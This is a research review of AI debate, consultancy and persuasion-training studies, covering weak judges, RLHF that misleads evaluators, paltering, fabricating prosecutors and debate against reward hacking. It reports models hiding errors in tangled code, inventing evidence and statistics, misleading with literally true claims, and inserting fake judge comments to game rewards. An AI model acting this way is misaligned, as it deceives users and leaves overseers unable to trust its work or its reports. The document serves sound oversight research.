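Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a condition that distinguishes the judges that debate helps from those it doesn't. In their debates, one model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. A second copy of that model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Neither speaker has to defend a view it thinks is wrong. The study compares this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

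The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Software could check every solution.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which penalizes a judge for approving everything. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100. The judge is right 75% of the time but catches no mistakes. Its F1 score for correct solutions is 86%, the harmonic mean of the share of approvals that were deserved (75%) and the share of correct solutions that it approved (100%). Its F1 score for incorrect solutions, calculated the same way from rejections, is zero because it rejected nothing. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, or 43%.

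| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
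| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself, among the reviewed transcripts in which it reached the correct verdict. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate.

They conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check the criticism instead of just summarizing it as testimony. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, within the margin of error, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. In all five pairings, a model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone wasn't enough.

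Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The two parts of the condition also held or failed together in every pairing, so the results can't show which one matters. Debate helped the most capable pairings, so some other aspect of capability could explain the benefit.

A further test more directly supports the part about the critic's advantage. Elasky and colleagues gave the transcripts from the first pairing to a stronger judge, the same model as the debaters. Macro-F1 rose from 69% to 81% with consultancy but only from 83% to 84% with debate. The critic had less to add because the new judge could already find most of the errors.

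In the three pairings that benefited, judges who saw the critic's opinion scored within three points of the critic itself, so they could have done about as well by copying its verdict. Copying would be safe only with an honest critic, and these critics were free to give their own opinions. The experiment shows that a weak judge can use a better critic's opinion, but it doesn't test whether the judge would notice a critic that was trying to mislead it.

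The critic's first message produced all the measurable gain. In the pairings that benefited, judges gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether or not they saw the later rebuttals. More text alone doesn't explain the gain, because adding a second independent consultant on the programming problems made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one. Rebuttals might still help in training, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

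Much of the benefit came from judges rejecting more incorrect solutions. The false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points in the pairings that benefited, while judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. This would matter in training, where each false positive rewards a mistake.

An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers seemed to show the opposite. On a programming benchmark called BigCodeBench, the false positive rate was 90% with debate and 30% when the judge saw only the answer. They traced the difference to faulty tests and task descriptions. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both end dates. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test required nine values. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten values, and the judge approved them, but the test marked them wrong. Faulty tests like this can make a debate look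 misleading when the judge is right. An automated review flagged at least one problem in 57% of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks.

### People judging unfamiliar or contested claims

Two studies tested human judges on factual claims, without giving the debaters a story to quote from. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies that many people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and molecules that mirror those found in living things. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only funded research and then gave up.

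Participants first chose the statement they believed, then read a three-round debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers included roughly equal numbers of people who held a true general belief about the technology and people who held a false one, such as the belief that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied a subject on which people already had strong opinions, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The debaters, copies of GPT-4o, could cite both reliable and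 misleading web pages, which the judges could not open.

| Study and judges | Debate: accuracy before and after | Consultancy: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, all judges | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

In the study of unfamiliar technologies, about 21% of judges switched from the false statement to the true one after debate, and 4% switched the other way. After consultancy, roughly equal numbers switched in each direction. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger rise than debate produced, without making judges more accurate.

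The study's 507 participants were spread across five experiments, so the debate result comes from only 92 people and the consultancy result from 80. With groups this small, the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. The evidence that debate improved people's answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it left them more accurate than consultancy would have. Even after debate, judges who began with a false general belief were correct only 44% of the time, up from 20% but still worse than guessing.

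In the COVID-19 study, debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges by almost the same amount, about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant), because consultancy misled mainstream judges more. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, 40% of mainstream judges kept that answer, compared with 61% of sceptics.

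Rahman and colleagues also scored the judges' stated confidence using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the average score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so after hearing a consultant the judges would have scored better by always saying 50%.

The comparison was not fully fair to consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised, and perhaps more careful. Before hearing any arguments, they were hardly more accurate than the consultancy group, but if they read more carefully, they might still have learned more from the arguments.

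### Model judges that may already know the answer

Language models were much more familiar with the technologies. Before reading a debate, the five commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested chose the true statement 85–93% of the time. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, the only statistically significant change among the five. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate, which was not quite significant, and from 84.4% to 76.6% with consultancy.

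Three small open models also became less accurate, though only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72% to 48%, was significant. The order of the arguments strongly affected these judges. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second, compared with 83% and 42% for Llama-3.1-8B. Order had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Judges swayed by order as much as Gemma and Llama were are hardly weighing the arguments, so their errors are weak evidence about whether truth is easier to defend.

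To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed model judges to hold a true or a false general belief. With these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50% to 60%. GPT-5.2 became more accurate when it had the true belief, but its accuracy fell from 17% to 6% when it had the false one. These results are hard to interpret because the judge was told to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction.

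Rahman and colleagues got better results from a similar method, in which they gave GPT-4o the background and COVID-19 beliefs of individual human judges. With debate, these simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona and 70.1% for the human judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode what the models already knew.

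Rahman and colleagues used only model judges for climate claims, so these results do not show how people would respond. Accuracy rose when a consultant argued for the right answer and fell sharply when the consultant argued for the wrong one, but it was more stable with debate. A judge who called every claim true would have been right about 80% of the time.

### Voting and discussion among judges

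Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. After collecting individual answers, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met, and counted each group's votes. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. This was the best result of any method they tried with people, though only two more groups got the right answer than with simple voting.

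Weighting by confidence makes sense if confident people are right more often. After a debate, judges whose confidence was at least 75 points were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. People who discussed a debate in small groups became more confident but not more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Discussion had more worrying effects on panels made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold the true general belief and some the false one. In panels of three, outnumbered judges who began with the true belief gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those who began with the false belief gave up a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the rates were 16.5% and 8.6%. The gap in the three-judge panels was not statistically significant, and the judges with the false belief may just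 have followed their instructions more firmly. Requiring a panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%.

The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. With seven judges, 27.8% of the outnumbered judges who began with the false belief corrected their answer, while only 11.1% of those who began with the true belief abandoned theirs. Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58% to 64%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models alone. The result still fits the theory that a jury helps most when its members don't share errors.

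### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compare debate with different alternatives. Judges usually answer more accurately after a debate than after hearing a consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time, since that consultant often misleads them. Debate is less likely to improve on the answers judges give alone, especially when they already know the subject. People in both human studies had a lot to learn from a debate, but most of the commercial models had little room to improve because they started near the top of the scale.

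The human studies also left the debaters with more information than the judge. No story was hidden from the judge, but the debaters could supply relevant facts that the judge lacked. In the COVID-19 study, the debaters also had sources that the judge couldn't read. The programming problems and logic puzzles are a better test of whether debate can make up for a difference in reasoning ability, because the judge could see everything needed to check the answer. Debate helped on those tasks in three of five pairings.

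Because the debaters had no text to quote from, judges also had no easy way to verify their claims. In the first round of the debate about supersonic flight, one side described Concorde's commercial service. The other side, writing at the same time, argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had never heard of Concorde could only choose the account that sounded more plausible. Khan and colleagues had warned that judges might have to do this without verified evidence. This problem may help explain why people reached only 58% accuracy here but 88% with verified quotations from a story, although the questions and debaters also differed.

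Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues' results fit this idea, since both their weakest judge and the judge as strong as the debaters did worse with debate. But people benefited from debate even though they probably had far less knowledge of the technologies than Claude Opus 4.5, so a single scale of ability cannot explain all these results. People and small models may be weak in different ways. Someone who knows nothing about supersonic aircraft can still follow an argument about them, but a small model may favour whichever argument comes first even when it has the relevant facts.

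The opposite results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 are harder to explain. Both judged debates from the same collection and started with almost the same accuracy. One change was barely significant and the other narrowly missed significance, so chance may account for some of the difference. The condition that Elasky and colleagues propose could also explain it, if GPT-5.2 checked the debaters' claims and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Testing that would require reviewing how each judge reached its verdicts and measuring how often the debating model knew the right answer, and Carro and colleagues report neither.

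## Training one speaker to win approval

In most of the debate experiments described so far, researchers did not train the models to win, and an opponent could reply to every claim. Ordinary RLHF does train the model to win people's approval, and nobody else in the conversation has a reason to point out what it got wrong or left out.

### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this training affects people's ability to check a model's work. They distinguish three rewards. The *oracle reward* measures whether an answer is correct. The *human reward* measures whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct. The *training reward* is an automatic imitation of the human reward. The imitation may have the same weaknesses as people, so a model that learns to exploit it may also fool people.

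The experiment used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered two-option questions about QuALITY passages and argued for its choice. One version of the training reward imitated judges' verdicts in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Another imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models.

In the second task, a coding model of the same size wrote programs for difficult algorithmic problems, each with about 34 tests. In a pilot study, people checked a program with only two or three simple tests of their own, so the training reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness. The correlation between different people's verdicts was only slightly higher, at 0.63.

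The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
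|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judges' verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't depend on which questions it could answer.

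An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. If about half of the model's answers were right, the evaluators must have approved wrong answers more often than right ones, so their approval would have been weak evidence that an answer was false.

Carelessness doesn't explain the change. The readers used their full three minutes before and after the model's training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the task and reward, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model's training.

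The model had learned to make its mistakes harder to see. Both versions invented evidence, but the untrained model's evidence was often irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model kept to one answer. On a question about the economics of open-access journals, it invented statistics that the evaluator cited as proof that the answer was correct.

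In the programming task, the trained model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which these programs often passed. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear structure made the bug easy to find.

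As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models directly on the oracle reward. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less. On the passages, part of this difference arose because the reward did not depend on the explanations, which were generally unconvincing. Evaluators often answered "unsure", which the study counted as rejection. The programming control is more encouraging, because evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

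The study did not vary the evaluators' skill, and it asked them only whether an answer was correct. Three minutes is also little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Evaluators with more time or expertise might resist these tactics better, but developers often collect feedback from people who spend even less time on each answer.

### Whether the reward could detect a right answer

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that this was ordinary RLHF and attribute much of the result to missing information. The training code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from what remained. The reward model was given only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without any of the passage.

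The model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check its answers. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. The reward depended on little except how the argument sounded, so it gave true answers no clear advantage.

They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. With the Chatbot Arena reward, training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

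The rerun did not include human evaluators. A model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing, so the false positive rate might still have risen. Chandna and colleagues also did not retrain with the reward that produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, which was based on judges' verdicts. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and question only how much of it appears in normal training.

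According to the ICLR Blogposts article, Wen and colleagues consider the limited information a deliberate feature, since real evaluators can't check everything either. That is a reasonable defence of using a reward model that hasn't read the passage, because a busy rater might not have read it, but a weaker defence of hiding most of the passage from the model being trained, which left it little choice but to argue confidently for answers it couldn't check.

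This criticism applies less to the programming result, because a program must be at least partly right to pass two tests. But the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The length limit may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read.

### Knowing the truth and not reporting it

A model trained for approval might lose track of the truth, or it might still represent the facts accurately but stop reporting them. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth.

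Their *Bullshit Index* compares what a model believes with what it tells the user. For each statement, *p* is the probability that the model gives to the statement being true when asked a multiple-choice question. The model's claim, *y*, is 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that it is false. The index is

1 − |correlation between *p* and *y*|.

Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to half of a set of statements and 10% to the rest. If it asserts the first half and denies the second, the index is 0. If it lies consistently by doing the reverse, the correlation is negative but the index is still 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. If it asserts every statement it believes and nine-tenths of those it doubts, the index is about 0.77.

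The main experiment used a shopping assistant built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The user wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or nothing about whether it had it. Liang and colleagues compared the assistant before and after RLHF aimed at users' immediate satisfaction.

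| What the assistant's information indicates | Claims the feature is present, before RLHF | Claims the feature is present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Satisfaction improved, and more than 80% of the trained assistant's responses received the highest rating. But the assistant's claim that a product had the feature became much weaker evidence that it did. Before training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to make that claim when it was true as when it was false. After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely.

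The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29. The assistant's multiple-choice answers changed much less than its claims to users, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it mostly still had the correct information but was no longer committed to reporting it. This is consistent with how the assistant was rewarded, because a user who can see only the price can't penalize a false claim about anything else.

Training also increased *paltering*, the use of literally true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. A fact-checker who looked only for false statements would miss it. In a regression on the value of users' eventual choices, the estimated loss from a paltering response grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's utility scale, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6.

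The paltering results are less certain than those on product features. An AI judge labelled the responses, and although it matched the majority of human raters 70–90% of the time, those raters agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance. Outside the shopping task, on 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant, each of the four types of misleading language that the study tracked became about 8–10% more frequent, compared with 27–58% in the shopping task.

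### Simulated buyers, voters and readers

Companies and political campaigns may train models to win customers or votes rather than high ratings. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, each choosing between two messages.

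The researchers trained the models to imitate whichever message the majority preferred. In a second method, *text feedback*, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. Choosing between only two messages is mild selection, and the gains were modest. With text feedback, the trained models beat their untrained versions in 50.5–57.5% of comparisons.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

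| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

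Percentage increases make some of these changes look larger than they are. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, is an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more sales pitches in 1,024. Still, most of the changes were increases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

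Llama's social media posts were the exception, because their disinformation rate fell with both training methods even though the trained model won more often. Llama started with far more disinformation than Qwen, and both models ended near 5% after text feedback. The simulated readers may have favoured moderate exaggeration, but two models are too few to establish that.

Misleading content also didn't always help the model win. When Qwen learned only from the winning sales pitches, its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but it beat its untrained version only 50.1% of the time. Some of the harm may therefore be a side effect of training the model on its own writing, rather than something the audience rewarded.

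El and Zou tested one of the gains with people. Participants saw pairs of Llama's product descriptions, one from before training and one from after, and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They picked the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The simulated buyers therefore predicted people's preferences well in this case, but the test did not measure whether anyone believed a false claim.

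Training for persuasion doesn't always have a measurable effect on people. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues had 835 Americans read texts about ten political issues. They began with a Llama model that they had trained on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing requests to persuade. Training it to imitate persuasive arguments increased the change in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of arguments, one of which had persuaded people more than the other, added only 0.03, which could be due to chance. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so the study can't show whether either stage made the arguments less truthful.

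### A prosecutor who could invent evidence

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), by Wei, Desai and colleagues, applied far heavier optimization. It used cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose records from 1674 to 1913 supply a numbered list of evidence for each case. A Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor and had three rounds to convince a juror, played by a larger Qwen model. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The reward did not depend on whether the defendant was guilty.

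A neutral juror began at 50%, and a "stubborn" one began at 10% and was told to demand overwhelming proof. The researchers trained each prosecutor for 100 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,121 cases and tested it on another 100 cases.

Against the stubborn juror, the smaller model's average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and the larger model's from 0.37 to 0.86. This juror started at a 0.10 probability of guilt, so its average final probability was about 0.96. With an average that high, the juror could hardly have been distinguishing strong cases from weak ones.

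The prosecutors also invented more evidence, fabricating about one claim per case before training and more than six afterwards. In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor told the juror about a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a pub, neither of which appeared in the evidence. It also said the evidence now put the probability of guilt above 90%.

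Training against the more sceptical juror led to more fabrication. The smaller model invented evidence in 73% of cases after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all cases after training against the stubborn one. In Milgrom's model, a sceptical buyer forces the salesman to disclose everything, but only because the salesman can't lie. The juror in this experiment was told to assume that the prosecutor might leave things out but that whatever it revealed was true. The prosecutor was told to be honest, but nothing enforced this, and training rewarded it for exploiting the juror's trust.

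The prosecutor models also fabricated substantially more outside the courtroom, when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, even though they had not been trained on these tasks. For the larger model, the number of fabricated claims more than doubled.

### Why honest arguments did not win out

Honest methods also worked on the juror. Wei and colleagues classified 42 persuasion strategies, 31 as acceptable and 11 as misaligned, and looked for them in 8,800 transcripts. They removed the average effects of each case, model and type of prompt, so that a strategy would not look effective merely because prosecutors used it in easy cases. The strategies most strongly associated with a larger shift in the juror's belief included misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe. Logical argument and *anchoring*, which uses the first piece of information as a reference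 point, were also associated with larger shifts.

The reward did not distinguish among these strategies, so training could favour whichever ones were easiest to find. A speaker can fabricate a confession in any case, but a logical argument is limited by the evidence. This may explain why training increased fabrication so much even though honest arguments were also rewarded. However, the associations don't prove that any strategy caused the juror's view to shift. The strategies classed as acceptable also include time pressure and appeals to existing beliefs, which can help a false claim as easily as a true one.

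### Lying or failing to notice

A fabricated claim could be a lie or a mistake. To separate the two, Wei and colleagues collected invented claims from before, during and after training and asked the prosecutor whether each was a true fact about the case. They treated a claim as deception if the prosecutor recognized it as false, and as *hallucination* if the prosecutor accepted it as true. They asked the question both on its own and in the middle of the trial, just before the claim had appeared.

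Both explanations had some support. Claims from later in training were easier to recognize as false, so the inventions had become more blatant. But when the researchers showed the same claims to different versions of the model, the later versions accepted more of them as true. All versions made more errors during a trial than outside it. The method is limited because a model that can identify a falsehood when asked may not have checked the claim as it wrote it.

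The decline in recognition contrasts with Liang and colleagues' finding that the shopping assistant's beliefs stayed mostly intact. The tasks may explain the difference. The assistant's task depended on one fact about one product, while the prosecutor's required comparing a claim with a long list of evidence.

Wen and colleagues looked for signs of deception inside the model by training a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect faulty programs. The probe worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. Methods that detect deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that develops during ordinary training, perhaps because the approval-trained model has no separate internal state for "this answer is wrong".

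### Keeping the persuasion and removing the lies

Wei and colleagues tried three kinds of remedy. They first gave the prosecutor definitions of every acceptable and forbidden strategy. In some runs, they also trained it on 614 transcripts in which an auditing model had found no forbidden strategies. Before reinforcement learning, these steps reduced the number of misaligned strategies per case by 6–45%, depending on the model and the source of the transcripts. Most of the benefit faded once training rewarded belief shift. The prosecutor sometimes acknowledged in its written reasoning which strategies the rules prohibited, but still used them in its speech to the juror.

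Another remedy was to train the model to recognize fabricated claims while also training it as a prosecutor. The model became nearly perfect at recognizing them but used almost as many misaligned strategies as before, so an inability to recognize fabrications can't have been the main cause.

The most effective remedy was to penalize misaligned strategies in the reward. The auditing model looked for each of the 11 strategies, and the prosecutor lost 0.3 points for every one it used. After 200 steps, the number of misaligned strategies had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. When the prosecutor was first trained on clean transcripts from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 72% and 61%.

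The prosecutor's persuasiveness improved less when it was also trained to be honest. With the penalty alone, the belief shift grew by 27% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger one, compared with 76% and 132% when the reward ignored how the prosecutor won. Adding the clean transcripts raised these gains to 31% and 49%. The best of these small models struck a balance between persuasion and acceptable conduct similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

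Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what to conclude. Strategies that distort the facts, including fabrication, were harder to remove. The auditor model that assigned the penalties also measured the result, so the prosecutor could have learned to deceive in ways that the auditor missed. Human annotators agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts on 30 transcripts, some from prosecutors trained with the penalty.

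The same Qwen model served as juror and auditor. It accepted the fabrications as a juror but could identify them as an auditor, because the auditor had the full list of evidence to check them against. A similar penalty would be much harder to apply when nobody has such a list.

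## Training debaters against each other

The prosecutor that Wei and colleagues trained could invent a confession because nobody in the courtroom would object. An opponent might have exposed the lie, but debate training also rewards that opponent for winning, so it may also learn to mislead.

### Early training on hidden stories

In 2023, Anthropic made the first attempt to train debaters against each other. Versions of Claude 2 argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't see. Each debater wrote one statement without reading the other's and was rewarded, through reinforcement learning, according to how strongly the judge favoured its answer. The debaters became more persuasive as training continued.

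Judge accuracy on 500 new questions also rose, from 73.1% to 77.7%, but the same run trained the judge on correct answers. Each figure averages over weaker and stronger debaters, so the rise reflects a better judge. Accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' Elo ratings.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that training debaters to win raised the accuracy of a judge that stayed fixed. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model that the researchers had tuned on human verdicts. The debaters first learned to imitate existing debates. They then trained on pairs of their own speeches, learning to favor the one that left the judge more confident in their side. Their win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

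The researchers trained consultants in a similar way. The judge accepted their answers 36% of the time before this training and 50% afterwards, but became no more accurate. The judge must therefore have accepted both right and wrong answers about 14 percentage points more often, which made its acceptance weaker evidence that a consultant's answer was right.

Training also led debaters to quote 96% more words from the story and consultants to quote 70% fewer, although the trend for consultants was barely significant. In the trained consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quotations were repeated from the first. When an untuned GPT-4o judged the same models, its verdicts on which debaters were stronger had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

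The judge was equally accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, so rebuttals don't explain debate's advantage here. The researchers suggest that unsupported claims look weaker beside an opponent's evidence, and that training therefore rewards them less.

### A critic in mathematics training

These debaters could quote from a story and had an assigned answer to defend. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) removed both features in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The model played both a solver, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong.

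The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that the researchers never updated. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The solver began slightly below that level but soon overtook it. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. They compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge read the solution without any criticism, and with training that rewarded correct final answers directly. They measured the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Like macro-F1, it penalizes a judge for approving everything.

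Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's reliability steadily fell. The solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

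The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth. The two-point gain is small and comes from three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

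The levelling-off matters more in practice because developers who need an AI judge usually have no answer key. They see only a reward that keeps improving, so they can't tell when to stop ordinary RLAIF at its peak.

The solver trained without a critic learned to insert fake comments from the judge or from the opponent its instructions had told it to expect. These crude tricks appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic did not develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

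Letting the judge compare two solutions did not work as a substitute for a critic. The solver exploited the judge even faster, because the judge often preferred one solution for reasons other than correctness.

### The critic learns to exploit the judge too

In preliminary experiments without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post about the paper of the same name. A likely reason is that when the critic always wins, the solver gets the same reward for right and wrong solutions, so it has nothing to learn from.

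The main experiments therefore limited criticism to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized anything longer. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

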